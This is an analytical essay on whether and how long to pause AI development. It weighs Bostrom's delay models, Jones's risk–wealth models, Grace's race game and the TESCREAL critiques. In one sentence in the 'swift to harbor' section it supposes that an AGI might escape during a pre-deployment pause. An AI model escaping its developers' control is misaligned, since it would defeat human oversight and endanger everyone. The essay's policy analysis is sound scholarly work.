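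The 2.5 percent annual death rate is too high for judging short delays. It gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it implies that about 200 million people die in the first year, more than three times the true number. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's model therefore justifies only about five months of delay to avoid one percentage point of extinction risk, while the actual number of deaths would justify 16 months. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, realistic death rates would make the best wait roughly ten years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 7 percent. Bostrom asked readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, but this error consistently makes launching early look better than it is.

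### Discounting and a better life

Some people value a benefit less the later it comes. If they discount each future year by 3 percent, most of a 1,400-year life counts for very little, and the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. The best waiting times also get longer. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the best policy changes from launching now to waiting 29 years.

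Hope for a better life shortens the best wait. Suppose the discount rate is 3 percent, the initial risk is 50 percent, and safety improves by 10 percent a year. The best wait is 11.3 years if superintelligence only lengthens life, 6.7 years if it also makes life twice as good, and 4.1 years if it makes life ten times as good. However good life becomes, the best wait never falls below about three and a half years. When the possible gain is large enough, the best wait depends on the chance of reaching it, and waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk outweighs deaths during the delay and the discounting of later benefits.

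In Max More's bet against Joy, relinquishment was permanent, so a bigger prize always justified a bigger risk. When people can launch later instead, even someone who hopes for paradise should refuse to launch at a 50 percent risk that is falling by a tenth each year.

Discounting can also shorten the wait, because impatient people dislike postponing a better life. In the same case, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes twice as good.

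Bostrom also allows for people who value each extra year less than the one before. Using a typical estimate from health economics, he finds that this lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. Even these more cautious people would launch at about a 21 percent risk that everyone dies.

### Priority to the worse off

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner, because the old and the sick have less time to wait and people whose lives are miserable have less to lose. People in poor countries are younger on average but still have fewer years left than people in rich ones, so an earlier launch is also in their interest.

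Bostrom considers the view that a life is full at about seventy, after which more years add little. On that view, the old would gain less from superintelligence and the young would have more to lose, so people should wait considerably longer to launch it. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

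The study shows that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk a grandchild's life for a chance to extend their own. Bostrom replies that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, so these concerns roughly cancel out. The argument about poverty also assumes that poor people would get the treatments.

### Longer lives or greater wealth

Bostrom's models measure the benefits of AI mainly in years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) compared longer life with another hope, great wealth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of human extinction, a figure he chose for illustration. Society should then keep using AI until a year of life is worth g/δ (here 10) times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of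 life is now worth about six times average annual consumption (roughly $250,000 compared with $40,000).

The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, and society should use AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, extra wealth soon matters much less, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio of growth to yearly risk (g/δ) falls to 5, and society should not use AI at all.

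In Jones's second model, society takes a single extinction risk when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in several cases.

| What AI brings | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a life. Halving the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, justifies a risk of more than one in four. Extinction and ordinary death both shorten people's lives, so a lower death rate can make up for a risk of extinction in a way that more consumption cannot. Of the two transhumanist hopes, defeating ageing is therefore a much stronger reason to accept the risk than abundance is.

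Jones counts future people as well as the living, and finds that giving the future more weight can make society accept a larger risk. With less discounting, the highest acceptable risk passes 90 percent if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation also lives longer. The apparent contradiction with Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" arises because Jones's society must adopt AI now or never, while Bostrom's could wait and still have nearly all of its future. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until nobody can make it any safer.

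### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Researchers will probably learn more about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) once they have a system to study. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a pause between building it and deploying it widely. In his scenarios, safety work lowers the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25 percent a year for the next year. The rate then falls to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and to 2 percent after that.

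In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk, now 50 percent, falls by 10 percent a year, to about 30 percent when AGI arrives. The best pause lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to about 15 percent. If the risk is 20 percent today, the best pause is 3.6 months.

Both pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumes safety research slows, 0.3 and 1.3 years after AGI arrives. Many of the other results fall at the same times, or at 6.3 years, when he assumes progress slows again. The model therefore gives a good reason to pause while researchers are learning quickly, but its precise durations mostly follow from his assumptions about when research slows.

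If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would often do best to hurry. With a 20 percent risk and AGI five years away by default, their best option would be to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

Tests can make the pause more useful. In another model, nobody knows the initial risk, and each test fails with a probability equal to the risk at that moment. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In some other scenarios, testing leads to an earlier launch. Tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

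The advice to build AGI quickly and then pause assumes that AGI is safe to keep while researchers study it. Bostrom models a doubling of the general death rate during the pause, which makes the best pause somewhat shorter. He does not separately model the chance that the AGI escapes or that somebody steals it before the planned launch. Hurrying might also leave developers less careful and governments less prepared. If these dangers are large, people should do more of the waiting before they build AGI.

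### Which pauses could do harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to stop later, when stopping would help more. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military, with less openness and more risk of a coup. If warnings go unheeded and no disaster follows, the people who gave them may lose credibility. He also repeats older objections, such as the danger that work moves to less careful countries.

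Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which a single leading developer uses up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. He sees more danger in a moratorium imposed by one government, especially if it results from a movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. An international prohibition could avoid the problem of military exemptions, but he thinks it is the most likely to become permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban of this kind.

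Bostrom's preferred pause may be too short for his own recommendations. He writes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead. That lead would cover a pause of 3.6 months but probably not one of 1.3 years, so a longer pause would need rivals or governments to cooperate. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. They would have to arrange the inspections before AGI arrived, which is a reason to start some of the work on a treaty now.

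Most of these warnings are feasibility reasons against a pause, and someone who expected no cures from AI could share them. Bostrom also relies on a value reason in this paper, which is that people would die during a delay.

### Leaving out future people

Bostrom also published the paper on LessWrong, where several readers thought that leaving out future generations made the whole exercise misleading. One remarked that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He thinks the person-affecting view may be part of a more plausible moral view, and that it helps to work through a complicated subject one part at a time.

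The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was not satisfied with this kind of defence and accused Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying would be best if only people alive today counted. Häggström thought Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this half of the analysis before the other, since politicians or AI companies might act on what he had published.

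Bostrom had not hidden the impersonal case, which he had published several times since 2002. But he sometimes claimed more than his models support. In the working paper he wrote that it "becomes clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, even on very pessimistic assumptions, while in the LessWrong version he wrote only that it "becomes plausible".

Even a modest concern for future people changes the results a great deal. Suppose, as one reader proposed, that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, they could then wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

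Another reader compared two deals. In the first, a launch has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise lets everyone live for 1,400 years. In the second, somebody kills 97 percent of people at random and the rest live for 1,400 years. The two deals have equal value in Bostrom's simplest model because each person has the same chance of surviving. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, yet the first is worse for humanity, since it will probably leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the second deal also produces a very unequal outcome. These objections to the second deal don't make the first acceptable. Jones notes the same problem in his own model, where a 10 percent chance of extinction is equivalent to the death of a tenth of the population.

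### Other ways to live longer

If doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence, far fewer people would die while waiting for it. Bostrom models this by letting the death rate fall to 1 in 1,400 a year once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. In the scenario where AGI is available now, with an initial risk of 50 percent, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. He adds that even if the treatments did not exist yet, but people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years' time, since most of them would still be alive.

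One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though he models safety research in great detail. Others wanted him to include cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that later technology can revive them, because it might save people who die during a delay. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait. But he thought longevity medicine had advanced slowly so far, and that very few people choose cryonics even though existing methods may already preserve them well enough.

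Bostrom's doubts about anti-ageing medicine arriving before superintelligence are reasonable, but they don't replace an estimate of how likely it is. A 40-year-old who thinks there is an even chance of effective anti-ageing drugs within thirty years has much less reason to hurry than an 80-year-old. Bostrom's main results apply to someone who expects almost nothing from medicine until superintelligence arrives.

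### Preferences and consent

People also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. A critic on LessWrong wanted their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that superintelligence could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and that most people already don't understand the devices they use. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk.

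Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables in return for a thousand years of life, and he expects many would find the question absurd. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to impose the gamble on them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests. He wants at least "a solid majority of the world's population" to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

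The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient can refuse the operation, and if he accepts it, he risks only his own life. Launching superintelligence would risk everyone's life, including the lives of people who had refused. Bostrom replied that the patient still makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform the choice whoever makes it. He also expected that the processes deciding the outcome would not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", and thought the useful question was how people could influence them.

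## Weighing hope against infeasibility as causes

Bostrom included his hope for a longer life in an equation, so readers can see how much it adds to the case for launching superintelligence early. Most people who opposed a halt never did this. Someone who argued only about enforcement may still have opposed a halt because of what they hoped AI would bring.

### Four ways hope could have mattered

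Some people gave their hopes as a reason not to halt AI. Max More did when he turned down better odds of survival, and Amodei did when he wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits. What people wrote at the time is evidence that they gave this reason, but it doesn't prove that the reason decided their position, because someone campaigning against a ban may use any argument that might persuade.

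Hope can also be an unstated motive. A person may want the singularity too much to give it up, but argue that a halt would be hard to enforce because that argument persuades strangers. A later confession or a private message would show this, as would a habit of finding a new obstacle whenever somebody removes the old one. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares this habit to a friend's response when you invite her to the beach. The friend mentions a parcel that is due, then the wind, then a jacket that needs washing, and you may conclude that she doesn't want to go. Grace adds that some people raise obstacles like these to everything.

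A third possibility is that hope biased people's judgement of what was feasible. Someone with this bias sincerely believes that no halt could work, but would have looked harder for a way to achieve one if they had wanted it. Suppose that solving alignment and arranging a halt each have a 5 percent chance of success. A person who expects alignment to bring utopia, and a halt to bring only survival, might sensibly work on alignment because the outcome would be better. A biased person would put the chance of solving alignment at 20 percent and the chance of arranging a halt at 1 percent. Signs of the bias would include estimates that differ from those of equally informed people who don't share the hope, or a stricter standard of proof for a halt than for alignment.

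Hope may also have affected who joined the community without changing anyone's mind. The Singularity Institute set out to build a superintelligence, so most people who wanted to stop AI would have had little reason to join. If they had made up half of those who feared AI in 2000, the institute's supporters would still have been nearly unanimous against a halt, even if none of those supporters had reasoned badly. The best evidence of this selection would come from people who learned about the danger some other way, or who looked at the community and left.

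Because of these possibilities, a person's claim that a halt is infeasible is only weak evidence of their motive. Suppose 90 percent of people whose real objection is infeasibility make this claim, and so do 60 percent of people whose real objection is losing the singularity. Hearing the claim then multiplies the odds that infeasibility is the real objection by only 1.5.

### Grace's account from inside the community

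Grace runs AI Impacts, a project that studies questions about the future of AI. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she said the project was part of MIRI but "pretty separate". In December 2022, three months before the pause letter, she wrote that people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing AI down. She had spent months asking them why they dismissed it.

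Most of the reasons she collected were about feasibility or safety, such as arms races and ignorant regulators. But she also listed motives that people were less likely to endorse, including the wish to reach utopia in one's own lifetime. She wrote that reaching it a little later makes no difference to posterity, but that people alive now could die "on the cusp of a utopian eternity". Someone who believes in that future may be tempted to gamble on building safe AI in time.

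This is the most direct testimony that hope worked as an unstated motive, and it comes from someone who knew the people involved, but it is weak evidence. Grace included anything that had come up at least once in conversation or that seemed to her to be going on, and she didn't say how many people had admitted to this wish. She stressed that she had seen only her own part of a large community.

The other motives she lists mostly have nothing to do with living forever. People who were grateful for technology disliked siding with Luddites. Working out how to create a mind is a fascinating project. Opposing other people's work feels hostile, particularly when they are friends, and many AI researchers were friends of the safety community. The phrase "slow down AI" also made people think of sabotage or terrorism. A campaigner who had sought grants for protests later put the point about Luddites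 more harshly, saying that influential effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers) were terrified of seeming to lack the vision for the singularity. She was describing opponents who had turned her cause down.

Grace's strongest evidence of bias is a double standard. She wrote that the same people had thought they might design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, and had worked on it for a decade and a half. When that proved too hard and somebody suggested stopping the dangerous machines instead, they called it delusional to try to coordinate so many people. She argued that if they had been as easily discouraged about alignment, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 "and given up and gone home".

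Part of this has innocent explanations. A few gifted people might solve a technical problem by themselves, but a halt needs the cooperation of governments that in 2005 had never heard of the danger. Programmers and mathematicians also tend to prefer problems they know how to work on. Neither explanation accounts for how little they studied a halt. Grace found that people usually answered "of course not" and then avoided the subject.

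Grace listed valuable technologies that people slowed down out of caution, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Countries have also refrained, without a treaty, from genetically altering babies, even though doing so might make them more competitive. None of these technologies promised as much money or military power as AI, so the list doesn't show that a halt to AI would hold, but it does show that restraint is too common to dismiss quickly.

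### How the danger affects the race

Grace also questioned whether rivals would have to race. In her model, two players each decide whether to build AI. A player who builds loses one unit. If anyone builds, there is a chance d that everybody loses ten units in a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe and only one player built, that player takes ten units from the other.

Grace works out the case where d is 50 percent, but the same payoffs can be applied to any d. If your rival holds back, you expect 9 − 20d from building and nothing from holding back, so building is better only if d is below 45 percent. If your rival builds, you expect −1 − 10d from building too and −10 from holding back, so building is better if d is below 90 percent. Below 45 percent, the players are in an ordinary arms race. Between 45 and 90 percent, each does best to copy the other, so neither gains by breaking an agreement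 to hold back. Above 90 percent, each does better to hold back whatever the other does.

The thresholds depend on invented payoffs, as Grace says of her own figures. But the model shows how hope could lead someone to think a halt is infeasible without anyone noticing hope's influence. A person whose enthusiasm makes the danger seem small will see the situation as a race that nobody can stop. This fits Yudkowsky's account of his younger self, for whom disaster never felt real.

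It doesn't fit him after 2004, because by then he considered extinction the default outcome. On that estimate, a well-informed government would have no reason to build AI, so his pessimism about a halt had to come from expecting governments not to believe him. Grace thought persuasion was easier than people assumed. Strangers and taxi drivers had readily agreed with her that AI might be dangerous, and the median machine learning researcher in surveys gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that it would destroy humanity. But the players in her game would still race at that level of risk.

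### Wei Dai's complaint and the answers to it

In 2025 Wei Dai, who also criticised MIRI's old plan to build a Friendly AI, accused early safety researchers more generally of failing to stress that alignment might be impossible to solve in time without a long pause. He said that those who had since changed their minds had not properly acknowledged the mistake. He worried that people working on newer problems, such as AI welfare and the concentration of power, would repeat it and build careers and identities around their own solutions, making it harder to agree on a pause later.

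Dai found it remarkable that the field had been almost completely united behind building safe AI until 2022. Besides his own posts, the closest he could find to earlier support for a pause was a 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik on international cooperation, and Tomasik suspected that MIRI's kind of research would do more good. Dai overlooked Den Otter, who wanted AI research curbed in 1999, and Eugen Leitl, who argued for delay on the extropians list in 2001. But neither founded an institute or attracted a following, so selection may help explain why people later forgot them.

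One commenter denied that there had been an early refusal to face facts. He had thought since the early 1990s that a pause long enough to be useful was unachievable, and believed plenty of others had thought the same. He still thought so, and expected at most a "speed bump" too short to solve anything.

Another participant suggested three assumptions that would have kept people from considering a pause. People expected that AI would not need scarce computing power, so a ban would have to cover every home and office. They expected it to improve so fast that the public would not have years to talk to an AI and become alarmed. They also feared that publicity would spread dangerous ideas. All three assumptions appear in Yudkowsky's early writing or in MIRI's later secrecy about its research, and anyone who held them could reject a halt without hoping for the singularity.

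Transhumanist hopes can't fully explain why AI safety researchers didn't campaign for a pause before 2022. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, didn't share those hopes, and during the 2010s more of the field came to agree with him, including safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI. None of them campaigned for a pause in that period either. Some worked for companies that were building AI, so they may have had other reasons to keep quiet.

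### Would they have refused a halt that worked?

Asking whether someone would refuse to halt AI even if a halt were feasible is the most direct test of whether feasibility was their real objection. More said in 2000 that he would still have refused. Belrose would also have refused, but because she feared permanent tyranny.

Yudkowsky came close to answering in November 2021, when someone asked whether his grim outlook was due more to technical or social difficulties. He said technical, and he thought even several major governments could delay the disaster by only a few months or years unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. The questioner objected that this sounded like a failure to coordinate. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been considering a humanity with a telepathic hive mind. He added that he had written fiction about a world coordinated enough to shut down progress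 in its computing industry, but that Earth was never going to do that. He gave no sign of finding such a shutdown undesirable.

The commenter who had doubted long pauses since the early 1990s also passes. He wrote that he wouldn't stand in the way of people who tried for one and might even help a little.

So hope was enough to make More refuse, at least hypothetically, while Yudkowsky in 2021 and the commenter seem to have objected mainly to the chances of success. The test is weak because people give up nothing by accepting or rejecting an imaginary treaty. It also can't detect bias, because someone whose hopes had persuaded them that no halt could work would sincerely say they would welcome one that did. And "a halt that worked" is ambiguous, since many transhumanists would accept a thirty-year halt but not a permanent one.

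### Did the stance change while the values stayed the same?

If hope for a posthuman future made people oppose a halt, Yudkowsky should have kept opposing one for as long as he kept the hope, but he didn't. In a 2022 essay that Grace quotes, he wrote that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI, because graphics chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. He argued that if the most powerful developers all refrained, they would only postpone the disaster, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. By March 2023 he was asking governments for much of what such a stop would require.

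Yudkowsky kept his hopes. MIRI still wants humanity to build superintelligence one day. Émile Torres, in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying on a podcast that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get "god-like things" that cared about each other and had fun. A person can evidently hold an extreme version of the hope and still want AI stopped.

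But the result is less helpful than it looks, because Yudkowsky's estimates changed too. Even someone who cares only about reaching utopia should support a halt once careful developers seem almost certain to fail. We would therefore expect someone driven by hope to reverse position, as Yudkowsky did, after despairing of alignment.

It also weakens the simplest feasibility explanation, because he had lost far more confidence in alignment than he had gained in governments. When he rejected a halt in earlier years, "infeasible" had largely meant "less likely to work than solving alignment", and Grace suspects people of applying a double standard when they make that comparison.

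### Did people without these hopes agree?

Many people with no interest in becoming posthuman believe that nobody can stop a technology. Grace quotes Bostrom's observation that scientists facing a funding cut often say it is futile to block research because someone somewhere will do it anyway. Bill Joy reported hearing a similar answer from many people who responded to him. Grace also quotes a representative British survey, which found that respondents felt they had no control over AI's development. They blamed the power of companies or governments, or thought that technology follows its own course.

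People can therefore judge a halt infeasible without transhumanist hope. But these people are an imperfect comparison, because a scientist who defends her own funding has a stake in the answer, and a member of the public who feels powerless may still think that a government could act. The hope also isn't confined to transhumanists. The same survey asked about eight things AI might do, and people were more excited than worried about only two of them, making life easier and extending life.

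Others rejected Joy's proposal for reasons other than hope or infeasibility. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos didn't believe in the danger. He argued that people still can't say whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge future technologies in advance. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him as doubting that faster machines would become smarter and wanting to wait until the dangers had more support than "our imagination".

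The most informative comparison would be with people who feared AI as much as Yudkowsky did but wanted nothing from it. Joy was one, since he thought near immortality was the wrong utopia. Torres is another. According to Ozy Brennan's 2024 essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Torres supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research.

| Person | Hoped for a posthuman future | Feared the technology | View of stopping it |
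|---|---|---|---|
| den Otter, 1999 | Yes | Yes | For curbing AI |
| Joy, 2000 | No | Yes | For |
| More, 2000 | Yes | Somewhat | Against |
| Dertouzos, 2000 | No sign of it | No | Against |
| Leitl, 2001 | Yes | Yes | For a delay |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Yes | Yes | For |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Yes | No | Against |
| Torres, by 2024 | No | Yes | For |

The two people who feared AI but did not share the hope both wanted to stop it, while those who had both the fear and the hope were divided. This is consistent with hope having made some people willing to run the risk. But two people is a very small sample, and both are known for calling for a stop. Someone who feared AI, wanted nothing from it and thought it unstoppable would have had little reason to write essays about it.

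Newer campaigners may eventually provide a better sample. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US after the 2023 letter, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* that she felt a duty to protect "sentient creatures", including animals. If people with motives like hers support a pause far more often than those who came through transhumanism, that would suggest hope or selection as the cause. So far, ChatGPT confounds the comparison, because it brought in the newcomers and made a pause look more achievable at about the same time.

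### Gebru and Torres

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI ethics, and Torres make a much larger claim about motive. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism looks forward to people merging with technology and spreading through space, and rationalism here means the community that grew up around LessWrong. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their 2024 paper as an answer to what motivates companies to build AGI.

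Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think that the movement's racism and other prejudices persist among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Instead of AGI, they want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test against clear safety rules.

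Torres, a former member of the movement, argued in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, June 2023) that the people who want to stop AI and those who want to speed it up share the same vision, in which superintelligence brings abundance, immortality and a civilisation among the stars. Torres accepted that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but thought the vision was just as important.

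The historical part of this case is fairly strong. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a conference series that, according to Torres, helped DeepMind get its first funding from Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in DeepMind, later helped found the Future of Life Institute. Wei Dai, who has little else in common with Torres, also thinks MIRI's plans inspired DeepMind and OpenAI. If they are right, hope contributed to the race that now makes a halt so difficult, whether or not it affected anyone's opinion of a halt.

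Torres has less support for the claim that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One reader guessed that 5 to 10 percent of adults there are, and under 20 percent of technology company employees. Neither Torres nor the reader cited a survey.

The argument also has trouble explaining why anyone opposes a halt. Torres compares Yudkowsky with Gil Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerating AI, and finds that their worldviews differ significantly only in that Yudkowsky wants superintelligence to share human values. Yet Yudkowsky wants to shut down the research that Verdon wants to speed up. A hope they share can't explain that disagreement. It may explain why neither wants a permanent halt, and MIRI's own statements support Torres on that narrower point.

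Brennan's main objection is that Torres confuses what people believe with the assumptions behind their arguments. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both believe in voting and free speech, but not learn why they disagree about taxes. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the dispute over AI risk is about facts, because anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy. Brennan is right about why people worry, but Bostrom's 2026 tables show that facts alone don't settle how much risk is worth taking for a longer life.

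Brennan also asks how Torres would enforce a moratorium without threatening military force, which Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for proposing. Someone with no hopes for the singularity would find this question just as hard to answer.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh went further and called the acronym a conspiracy theory. Torres replies that they relied on a few social media posts and wrote before either inventor of the term had published anything on it. Hughes and Sennesh were still making their criticism in July 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?*. "Conspiracy" is a poor word for these links, since the people concerned mostly acknowledge them in public. *Against TESCREALISM* makes a better objection, that any view can be discredited by grouping it with bad ones. Grouping the seven movements is less arbitrary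 than that suggests, since they share founders and members, but Torres would still have to show that a particular belief is mistaken.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) takes a middle position. It distinguishes the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. It treats the ideas that Gebru and Torres attack as part of one such conception, which takes a stance on whether AGI is desirable. On this view, a person can reject the posthuman future and still care about safety, as many readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book presumably do.

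Some of the replies have the same fault as the criticisms they answer, which is to treat a claim's source as evidence against it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the charge that transhumanists expect a kind of heaven on Earth to twentieth-century arguments among theologians. That history may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the charge is false. Similarly, in the case against a halt, Ralph Merkle's desire for nanotechnology to succeed doesn't weaken his warning about partial bans.
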